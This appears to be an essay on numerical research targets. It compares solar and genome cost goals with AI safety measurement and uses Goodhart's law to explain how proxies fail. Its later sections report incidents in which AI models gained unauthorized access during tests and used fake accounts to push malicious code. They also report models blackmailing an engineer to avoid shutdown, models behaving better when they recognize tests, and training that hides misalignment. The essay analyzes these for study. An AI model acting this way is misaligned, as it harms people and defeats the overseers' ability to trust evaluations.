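The biggest drop began in 2008, when the centers switched to machines that read millions of short pieces of DNA at once. The cost then fell by 99% in about two years, far faster than the cost of solar power ever has.

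Sequencing met the $100,000 goal on time, but whether it met the $1,000 goal on time depends on what the price includes. In January 2014, the manufacturer Illumina announced a machine that it said could sequence a genome for $1,000. The price covered about $800 for chemicals, $140 for wear on the machine and $60 for preparing the sample. Customers had to buy at least ten machines, for $10 million or more, and keep them busy. The institute's own cost figures, which also include administration and utilities, didn't fall below $1,000 until 2019.

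Neither figure includes the cost of working out what the DNA means for a patient. Elaine Mardis, a geneticist who helped run one of the large sequencing centers, made this point in 2010 in *The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?* Cheap genomes can also miss repetitive stretches of DNA, because most are made by matching short pieces to an existing human sequence, which is much easier than assembling a new genome from scratch.

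People had similar arguments about SunShot's target, such as whether to include the developer's markup. The costs of both solar power and sequencing fell so far that the choice of what to count changed the date of success by only a few years. As with SunShot, it is hard to know how much the sequencing target contributed to the fall in costs, because companies were competing intensely to sell sequencing machines.

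### What did the successes have in common?

Solar panels and DNA sequencing both benefited from mass production and a ready, growing market. Factories made millions of nearly identical panels, and sequencing machines ran millions of identical reactions, so each improvement could be applied many times. Enhanced geothermal is starting to benefit from similar repetition, since Fervo drills one well after another in the same rock. Hydrogen has had too few buyers, and carbon removal depends mostly on voluntary ones.

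These conditions help, but they don't guarantee that a technology meets its cost target on time. Companies mass-produce batteries for a large and growing market, yet the cost of several types of storage fell by only 10–30% between 2021 and 2024, according to the Department of Energy. That is a drop of 3–11% a year, while a 90% cut in ten years requires about 21% a year.

A stable definition seems to matter more for recognizing progress than for making it. Sequencing got cheaper even though people disagreed about what a $1,000 genome included. But carbon removal may need a clear definition before it can make progress, because without one the cheapest project could be the one with the worst measurements.

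The evidence on steady funding is weaker. The genome program and SunShot both had fairly stable funding for years, and FORGE had it at least through 2024. But hydrogen received far more public money than any of them, and its estimated cost still rose. The 2025 cuts are too recent to show how losing that funding affects costs.

It also matters whether researchers can affect the largest costs. Much of solar's cost was in the panel, which manufacturers could improve, but most of hydrogen's cost is electricity, which hydrogen researchers don't produce. This evidence comes from a handful of technologies, and most of the Earthshots still have years left to run. But the department could have calculated in 2021 that a dollar per kilogram was largely a target for the price of electricity.

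## How can a numerical target mislead a research program?

A price per watt is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure. The U.S. Department of Energy wanted solar plants that would supply a large share of the country's electricity for decades, preferably with American equipment. SunShot's targets covered only the cost of those plants and their electricity, and an industry can meet targets like these without achieving the goal behind them.

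### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known description of this problem began as a joke about British banking. In 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money in Britain had a stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The next year, officials dropped direct limits on bank lending, partly because this finding suggested they could control the money supply through interest rates instead. Within about two years, the relationship broke down. Goodhart thought the new rules had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying more interest, so people held more money than the old pattern predicted.

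Goodhart described these difficulties in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984), a paper first presented in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists it as the first statement of Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell may have had the idea first, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Campbell's law holds that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was an experiment in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores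 stopped showing what the pupils knew, and the teaching suffered.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities.

Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which often occur together.

### Picking the luckiest estimates

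Any estimate of a project's promise contains some error, so a funder who picks the projects with the highest estimates tends to pick overestimated ones. Manheim and Garrabrant write the relationship between the measure, M, and the true goal, G, as M = G + noise.

Suppose applicants propose ways to make a solar plant cheaper. Their ideas would save 20 cents per watt on average, and the errors in their estimates vary about as much as the true savings do. If both follow a bell curve, then on average half of the amount by which a high estimate exceeds 20 cents is error. An applicant who promises 50 cents, or 30 more than average, will deliver about 35 cents.

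Choosing the project with the highest estimated savings can still yield a better-than-average project, but it may not if a few errors are enormous. Imagine 1,000 projects that could each save up to 20 cents, and one applicant whose spreadsheet mistake adds a dollar to its estimated savings. The funder will pick that applicant's project, which is probably no better than one drawn at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call it a weak Goodhart's law when pushing harder on a measure becomes useless, and a strong one when it does harm. They proved that the result depends on how the gaps between the measure and the goal are distributed, with frequent very large gaps making these failures more likely.

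In one SunShot funding call, the department chose 18 winners from 99 applications, so some of the forecasts it favored were probably too optimistic. The go/no-go points limited the damage because teams had to meet agreed criteria to keep their funding.

The 2017 announcement had a similar weakness, since it relied on panel prices during a glut, but this did little harm because costs stayed low.

### Going beyond the range where the measure works

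A proxy can track a goal well under ordinary conditions and fail under extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge built for winds of up to 100 miles per hour. It might still read 100 when the wind reaches 140, so a damage prediction based on it would be far too low.

Cheap solar electricity was a good proxy for useful electricity when solar supplied 1% of the country's power, but it became a worse one as solar grew and its midday output lost value. Staff at the U.S. Department of Energy didn't expect this to matter much by 2030. In their 2010 model, reaching $1 per watt raised solar capacity in 2030 from 40 gigawatts to 389, but storage only from 23 to 24.

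The photovoltaic target left out storage, but grid integration still received about a fifth of the solar office's budget in 2014. The U.S. Department of Energy also planned research on storage and solar forecasting, as well as university programs to train grid engineers. There is little evidence that the incomplete target left this work short of money.

The best-documented problem with cheap solar panels is broken glass. *Tough Break* (Silverman, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024) reports that at power plants around the world, the glass in solar panels had broken with no obvious cause, such as a storm or a flying rock. The affected panels had two sheets of glass, each less than 3 millimeters thick and usually 2, compared with the older standard of 3.2.

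Manufacturers strengthen this glass with heat, which leaves its surfaces under compression and its center under tension. The compressed layer's depth is about 20% of the sheet's thickness, or 0.64 millimeters in the older glass and 0.4 millimeters in the newer, thinner glass. A flaw 0.5 millimeters deep would stay within this layer in the older glass, but in the newer glass it could pass through the layer and split the sheet, even with nothing pressing on the panel.

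In the second quarter of 2025, the glass broke in about a third of the panels that the testing company Kiwa PVEL put through a series of mechanical stress tests, according to pv magazine's *Solar industry cost cutting sparks record wave of spontaneous glass breakage* (2026). Tristan Erion-Lorico, a vice president at the company, blamed cost-cutting and said that "we have eroded the safety margins." PV Tech's *New tests needed to explain high breakage rates* describes breakage rates of up to 10% at some recently built plants, and one case in which half the panels broke within nine months.

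This harm is real, but it is weak evidence against SunShot. The problem became noticeable around 2021, in a world market where buyers would have wanted cheaper panels anyway. Thinner glass also makes panels lighter. Silverman and colleagues found no single cause and listed several contributors, including larger panels and rough edges. Manufacturers also seem to have largely solved some older problems, such as power loss from exposure to light, according to IEA PVPS's *Degradation and Failure Modes in New PV Technologies* (2025).

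Still, a target in dollars per watt rewards a cheap panel even if it fails early. The next table gives the price at which a shorter-lived plant would produce electricity as cheaply as a $1-per-watt plant that lasts 30 years. It assumes a 7% discount rate and leaves out upkeep.

| Life of the plant | Price per watt for the same cost of electricity |
|---|---|
| 30 years | $1.00 |
| 25 years | $0.94 |
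| 20 years | $0.85 |
| 15 years | $0.73 |

A target in cents per kilowatt-hour depends on how long the plant is assumed to last, and nobody in 2017 could check whether a new plant would last until 2047.

### Pushing on something that isn't a cause

Two things can rise together without one causing the other. Suppose research teams with ten patents usually cut the cost of solar panels by 20%, and teams with two patents cut it by 5%, because good engineers produce both patents and savings. If a funder starts paying for patents, every team may soon have ten, some by splitting one invention into several applications, but solar panels would be no cheaper.

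SunShot's managers used a measure of this kind when they cited the private money that companies in its incubator had raised. Investors often back good technology, but their backing doesn't guarantee a successful industry. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the United States attracted 76% of the world's venture capital and private equity investment in solar in 2010. The country received only 9% of the debt financing, a much larger pool of money, and had 6% of the panel market.

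The price of solar was an equally poor guide to the health of American manufacturing. A breakthrough in an American laboratory could have lowered the price and helped American factories, but the Chinese expansion of 2011 lowered the price while American manufacturers lost market share. SunShot's target didn't cause that loss, but progress toward the target could easily have distracted people from it.

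### Gaming by others

People who know how a funder will judge them can change their behavior accordingly. In a well-known story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat with some caution, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. If a cobra costs 2 rupees to raise and the reward is 10, the officials are giving breeders a profit of 8 rupees for each cobra they raise.

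A solar developer could do something similar by moving costs out of the construction budget. One plant might cost $1.05 per watt to build and need $10 of upkeep per kilowatt each year. A second plant with flimsier parts might cost 99 cents per watt to build but need $20 of upkeep. Over 30 years at a 7% discount rate, the extra upkeep is worth about 12 cents per watt today. The second plant meets a $1 target, yet it costs about 6 cents per watt more in total.

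Suppliers can also cut costs in ways that buyers would find unacceptable. A factory that uses forced labor can charge less, and its panels still count toward a price target. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, companies can't import goods into the United States from China's Xinjiang region, a major source of silicon for solar panels, unless they show that the goods involved no forced labor. The law reflects serious concern about the solar supply chain, but it doesn't show how much of the silicon in the cheap panels of 2017 came from forced labor, or that SunShot's target encouraged the practice.

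The funder may also be tempted to game the target. The Department of Energy wanted SunShot to succeed and relied on a benchmark from one of its own laboratories, though there is little sign that the laboratory skewed the benchmark.

### What limited gaming in SunShot?

Most companies that made solar cheaper had no reason to game SunShot's number, because the Department of Energy didn't pay them for reaching it. They earned money by selling panels and plants, and their customers would have noticed if a "dollar-per-watt" plant cost two dollars per watt.

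Other researchers could also check the benchmark against the prices of real plants, as Berkeley Lab did.

It also helped that the target covered the full price of an installation, so companies couldn't meet it by shifting costs from one category to another. The department's rooftop prize, by contrast, required average soft costs of $1 per watt. A company with soft costs of $1.30 could have met that limit on paper by setting up a subsidiary to sell it panels for 30 cents per watt more than they were worth, then charging homeowners 30 cents less for labor and overhead. Homeowners would have paid the same total as before.

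These protections are much weaker for anything a buyer can't see on the day of purchase. According to Silverman and colleagues, panel data sheets are usually vague about how the manufacturer strengthened the glass and almost never cite a standard. A buyer can compare two prices immediately but may need years to discover which panel has the weaker glass.

### Work that pays off after the deadline

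A deadline can make a funder favor quick results. Suppose one project would cut costs by 5 cents per watt in 2019 and another by 20 cents in 2025. Only the first helps meet a 2020 target, even though the second is worth more in the long run.

SunShot faced this risk, but the evidence that it happened is mixed. Photovoltaic research lost a large share of its budget in 2014, though part of the drop may have been a change in accounting. But in 2011 the department funded several kinds of experimental solar cell that had little chance of reaching the market by 2020.

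Evidence from medical research suggests that short deadlines can harm research. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists funded by the U.S. National Institutes of Health. The Hughes institute gave scientists freedom to experiment and tolerated early failures, while the government grants had shorter review cycles and defined deliverables. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate.

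The comparison wasn't a randomized experiment, and highly cited papers are themselves a proxy. It also covered biologists who chose their own questions. A team building a turbine has a defined product and may benefit from quarterly checks. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to manage an entire research program by milestones.

### Vague goals distort research too

Removing the number would create a different problem, because researchers can justify almost any project under a vague goal. Between 2010 and 2017, the cost of electricity from home solar systems fell from 52 cents per kilowatt-hour to 16. If the department had promised only to make rooftop solar "more affordable," that would have looked like a great success. The 10-cent target made it clear that the cost still had to fall by more than a third.

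Officials may prefer goals they are sure to meet. Campbell (1969) argued in *Reforms as Experiments* that a government committed in advance to a reform "cannot tolerate learning of failure."

Vagueness also lets managers choose their evidence afterward. Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that managers can apply measures selectively to justify decisions they made for other reasons. A research funder could praise one project for its patents, another for its papers and a third for the jobs it created, without admitting that any had failed.

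SunShot also had a vague goal. In 2012, the U.S. Department of Energy listed "Global Competitiveness" beside the initiative's price targets but gave it no number or date. Manufacturing programs received about 40% of the competitive funding that SunShot listed for 2011, and the department had no clear way to tell from that goal whether the spending had worked.

### Safeguards and what they cost

One safeguard is to pair the target with a second measure that would get worse if people cut corners to meet the target. For example, the department could have tracked both the price of panels and the share that broke within five years. According to Manheim, each extra measure also needs protection from gaming and may make it harder for people to know what to work on. A second measure adds little if the same trick defeats both. For example, a manufacturer could pass both a strength test and a weather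 test by sending the laboratory specially made panels.

A quality floor is a minimum standard that a product has to meet before its price counts toward the target. The staff who proposed $1 per watt in 2010 included several floors, such as a 30-year life, recyclable parts and compliance with safety and environmental standards. But tests have to be able to show whether a product meets the floor. The industry's standard test for panels doesn't check how the newer materials around the cells break down, according to IEA PVPS, and the glass researcher Elizabeth Palmiotti told pv magazine that there was no solar-specific standard for glass.

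A badly written minimum requirement can also block better designs. A rule requiring glass 3.2 millimeters thick would have prevented some breakage, but it would also have excluded the glass-free panels that the U.S. Department of Energy hoped for in 2010. A rule about how long panels last avoids this problem but takes longer to check. In 2012 the department planned to test solar systems outdoors for three years in Albuquerque, Denver and Orlando, which is long enough to catch glass that breaks within months but not a defect that appears after 15 years.

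Independent measurement makes cheating harder, and in Texarkana an outside evaluator discovered what the contractors were doing. But it costs money and requires access to private data. It is also easy to cut: Berkeley Lab received almost none of the solar budget in 2025.

Manheim also suggests setting dates to review whether a measure still works. The department could have agreed in 2011 to reconsider its target once solar supplied 5% of the country's electricity, because storage would matter more by then. But reviews give officials a chance to relax a target they are about to miss, and researchers can't plan a ten-year project around a goal that may change. A funder can reduce both risks by deciding in advance which changes to allow.

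The hardest test to game is one that people don't know about. A funder could buy panels from ordinary distributors and choose the tests afterward, much as AI developers keep some test questions out of training data. Manheim warns that people may find secret tests unfair, that feedback comes late, and that the tests become less secret as people see what earns a reward. A secret test also can't guide engineers and investors the way SunShot's public price target was meant to, so it works better as a check on a target than as a replacement.

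## Why is AI safety harder to measure than the cost of solar power?

The harms that AI safety research tries to prevent could arise in different ways. People might use AI to attack computers or build weapons, or a system might be misaligned, meaning it pursues something its developers and users didn't intend. The three dangers in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its Claude models are misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

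Anyone with the invoices for a solar plant can check whether it cost a dollar per watt. The success of AI safety research is harder to measure because the main result, if it succeeds, is that a catastrophe doesn't happen, and that is also the result if there was never going to be one.

The table compares the two fields on six properties that made SunShot's target useful.

| Property | Large solar plants | AI safety |
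|---|---|---|
| Agreed unit | Dollars per watt or cents per kilowatt-hour | None |
| Threshold set by something outside the program | Price of competing electricity | Mostly developers' own judgment |
| Parts that add up to the whole | Module, inverter and balance of system | Safeguards that can fail together |
| Result outsiders can check | Published cost models and prices of real plants | Depends on what developers share |
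| Freedom of method | Any technology that is cheap enough | Any method, unless the target favors one |
| Closeness of the measure to the goal | Fairly close, since buyers want cheap power | Distant, since tests differ from real catastrophes |

### What would the unit be?

Solar analysts disagreed about inflation, plant size and markups, but those choices changed the estimated cost of a large plant in 2017 by at most about half. With AI, the choice of what to count can change a failure rate by a factor of thousands.

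Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, from tests where Anthropic thought internet access was possible. That is about one incident per 47,000 transcripts.

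After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first stage of the search found no sign of internet access in 98% of those transcripts, so the models had little opportunity to break into anything. With those transcripts included, the rate is four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, which looks 2,500 times better than the first rate.

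A third rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately turned on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

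Each of these figures depends on the task, the model's access to the internet and whether its usual safeguards were on, so none is a general rate of misbehavior for Claude. In a rate, a trivial violation also counts as much as a dangerous one. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plotted incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond its user's boundaries. These two scales are more informative than a count, but there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

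### Thresholds and sums

SunShot's staff could look up the price of wholesale electricity and work backward to a target of a dollar per watt. AI safety has no comparable market price, so someone has to decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and so far the developers have mostly made that decision.

Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons between its February and August 2026 risk reports. Even a fixed threshold can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR, which had seen extensive private data, thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

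The solar target was also a sum of separate costs, so if the inverter came in 3 cents too high, something else had to get 3 cents cheaper. Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low rests on eight main claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely." These likelihoods can't be added up like costs. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but noted that the evidence could still support "very low."

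Replacing the words with numbers would only partly help, because a developer has to know how safeguards interact as well as how good each one is. Suppose two safeguards each miss one harmful action in 100. If they fail independently, together they miss one in 10,000. If the same trick defeats both, together they still miss one in 100, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

### Clean records and rare disasters

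Bolinger and Seel made a useful estimate of the cost of large solar plants in 2017 from only 76 plants, because every plant has a price. AI safety is harder to measure because most tests end without a disaster, and each of those tests is only slight evidence about how often disasters happen.

Suppose a model fails seriously with probability p on each task, and the failures are independent. The chance of getting through n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

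(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failures, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
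| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks would get through 1,000 trials without a failure about 90% of the time. That failure rate may be good enough for a model that drafts e-mails, but not for one that could do catastrophic damage by failing once.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that testers notice every failure. Anthropic's four incidents show how both assumptions can fail. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so many clean runs elsewhere would have been weak evidence about the danger. The company's first search also missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Staff found that set only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

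### The model keeps changing

A hundred-megawatt solar plant is much the same product from one year to the next, but AI developers replace their models every few months. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and that of the next version, Mythos 5.1, on September 1. For the newer model, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

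Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials starts again with each model. If testers had run 1,000 trials on each of those ten days without a failure, the upper bound would still be three failures in 10,000. Evidence from earlier models is still useful because new models are usually similar, and Anthropic uses its experience with previous models in its argument. But it lists as one limitation of that argument that a model's capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get bigger.

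Tests of AI models also become less useful as the models improve, whereas an electricity meter works just as well when solar panels get cheaper. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. To do so by testing alone, it would have needed to develop more hard tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November, capabilities useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. This matters for safety because developers often argue that a model is safe partly because it isn't capable of doing much harm.

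### Models can recognize tests

An AI model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, whereas testing a solar panel doesn't change how much electricity it produces. If the model does behave better during a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in actual use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks of some kind but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of all tests. If the next version recognizes 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, a fourfold improvement, even though behavior in real tasks hasn't changed.

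This problem came up after the UK AISI test, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The test results alone fit both explanations, but only better training would show a research funder that the research was working.

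Anthropic also acknowledged in its risk report that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. This is hard to measure directly because a model that notices a test may not say so.

### Do safety scores just follow capability?

Even a score obtained honestly may not measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything that capability benchmarks didn't.

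They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

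| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
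| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark did. A developer could train a bigger model, watch these scores rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing.

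Crediting safety research for a higher score on TruthfulQA is similar to crediting SunShot for cheap panels. The higher score may help users, just as cheaper panels helped homeowners, but it would probably have happened without any safety research.

Small choices in measurement also matter. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, which is whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 96% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while another had only 20%.

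These percentages come from very old models, some of them tiny even by 2024 standards, so current models might give different results. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measures nothing meaningful would have one too. But a funder can easily repeat the calculation before choosing a target.

### Training on the test

Developers can also improve a safety score without making a model much safer in general. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. Some, for example, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then looked for training that would stop this.

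Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training material. They used older Claude models, which had finished their initial training before the test became public and so couldn't have learned about it during that training. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

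| Extra training material | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows have almost the same score, but the models were not equally well behaved. Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits of the models in other kinds of situations, and training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehavior there. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehavior, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma in its training material.

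A funder with a target of 1% on the original test would have judged the two methods equally successful. Kutasov and colleagues warned that training on test-like cases can be worse than useless for measurement, because it hides misalignment without removing much of it. They saw this effect, a fairly clear example of Goodhart's law, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such cases. It almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

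The experiment is more encouraging about letting researchers choose their methods. Few people would have guessed that training a model to give advice, or on stories about admirable AIs, would improve its behavior so much. A target that required training on realistic dilemmas would have ruled these methods out, much as a target for glass-free panels would have ruled out the silicon panels that made solar cheap. A behavioral target can leave researchers free to find such methods, provided some tests stay separate from training. But Anthropic designed the separate audits itself, so they could miss problems that nobody there had thought of.

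### What can outsiders check?

Solar researchers could check the official benchmark against real prices, but outsiders usually need the developer's help to check a claim about AI safety.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

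This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such ratings to judge safety research. If risk is low mainly because models can't do enough damage, it may rise with the next model even if alignment research is going well. A finding of low risk is also weak evidence if the same methods would probably have led to that finding even if the risk were higher.

The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed parts of it, but did neither. The internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

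METR got much more access for its next assessment, which was about how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and one that solar researchers rarely had about the price of a plant. Publishing the evidence wouldn't have settled everything, since METR wrote that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

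### Could measurement be the first mission?

Supporters of numerical targets can reasonably reply that solar cost looks easy to measure only because people had already worked out how to measure it. Before anyone could say whether a plant met SunShot's target, analysts had to agree on conventions such as the discount rate and the base year for inflation. Federal researchers had been tracking the cost of panels per watt since the 1970s, about 35 years before SunShot. AI safety may be at an earlier stage, in which case its first mission should be to build good measures.

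Anthropic has called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging," but researchers there and elsewhere have already built benchmarks and automated auditing tools, such as Petri, that measure common failures, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's rules).

Several useful reporting conventions would take little effort. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. Developers could also publish the number of trials behind each failure rate, whether the model had internet access, and which safeguards were on. Readers need these details to compare results, just as they need to know whether a solar price is in 2010 or 2017 dollars.

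Shared conventions would help less with AI safety than they did with solar. Accounting conventions helped analysts add up money that had already been spent. No convention can supply data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a model may still detect a test even if everyone agrees on how to run it. A measurement program would probably produce good numbers for common problems like sycophancy long before it did for rare and dangerous ones. Research money would then risk going to the problems with good numbers.

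Still, the case for doing this work early is strong, because AI systems are starting to do alignment research. Anthropic has had Claude train other models, without human direction, to score better on public benchmarks. An automated researcher can try far more ways to raise a score than a human team can, including ways that don't make a model safer.

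## Which numerical targets could AI safety research use?

Researchers already put numbers on some parts of AI safety. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time experts need to get around AI models' safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they don't know an answer. Other researchers plant flaws in models and count how many an audit finds. Two more possible targets come from older kinds of engineering: a limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a mathematical proof that software does what it should.

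The targets in the last column of the table are illustrations of what a funder might choose.

| Unit | Latest value | Who measures it | Possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours to defeat a model's misuse safeguards | Over 7 hours (2025) | AISI | 1,000 hours |
| Share of unknown answers that a model guesses | 4% to 59% (fall 2026) | Artificial Analysis | Under 5%, with no loss of knowledge |
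| Share of planted flaws that an audit finds | 59% (April 2026) | Mostly researchers linked to Anthropic | 90%, with few false alarms |
| Yearly probability of catastrophe | No agreed estimate | Nobody | 1 in 100 million |
| Share of critical software with a machine-checked proof | No count | Anyone with a proof checker | All software that confines AI agents |

### Hours to defeat a safeguard

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate systems to detect such requests. AISI tests these defenses by measuring how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which is a single attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests.

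AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat the second's.

Hours are a sensible unit here because AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail measure would show no progress. The measure also doesn't just follow capability, as many safety benchmarks do. In a related public competition, differences in models' general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attack.

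But a company could raise its hours without making its model much safer, by putting all its effort into the category that AISI tests. AISI found that the same model was often much easier to attack outside biology, and that simple, public attacks worked on some other recent models.

The result also depends on how much access the company gives testers. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some protections removed, and let it see the reasoning of its monitoring systems. Testers with that much access probably succeed sooner than outsiders would, so a company could improve its score by giving testers less access.

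The 7-hour figure is also getting old. The trends report covers models released up to October 2025, and AISI had not listed a second edition by late October 2026. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. If a computer does most of the searching, finding a jailbreak takes fewer expert hours even when the safeguards stay the same. Measuring the cost in dollars, including both labor and computing, would be less distorted by automation.

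OpenAI has published a different measure, the refusal rate. It reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, up from 59% for an earlier model. Refusal rates are easier to collect than expert hours, but an attacker can keep trying. If ten different attacks each have an independent 8.5% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%.

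### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as follows:

Guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the more knowledgeable Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, it listed 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The lowest rate it had listed earlier in the year was 17%. The firm changed its questions in October, so part of the drop from 17% to 4% may come from the new set.

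A model could score a perfect 0% by declining every question. In one earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with limited knowledge, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

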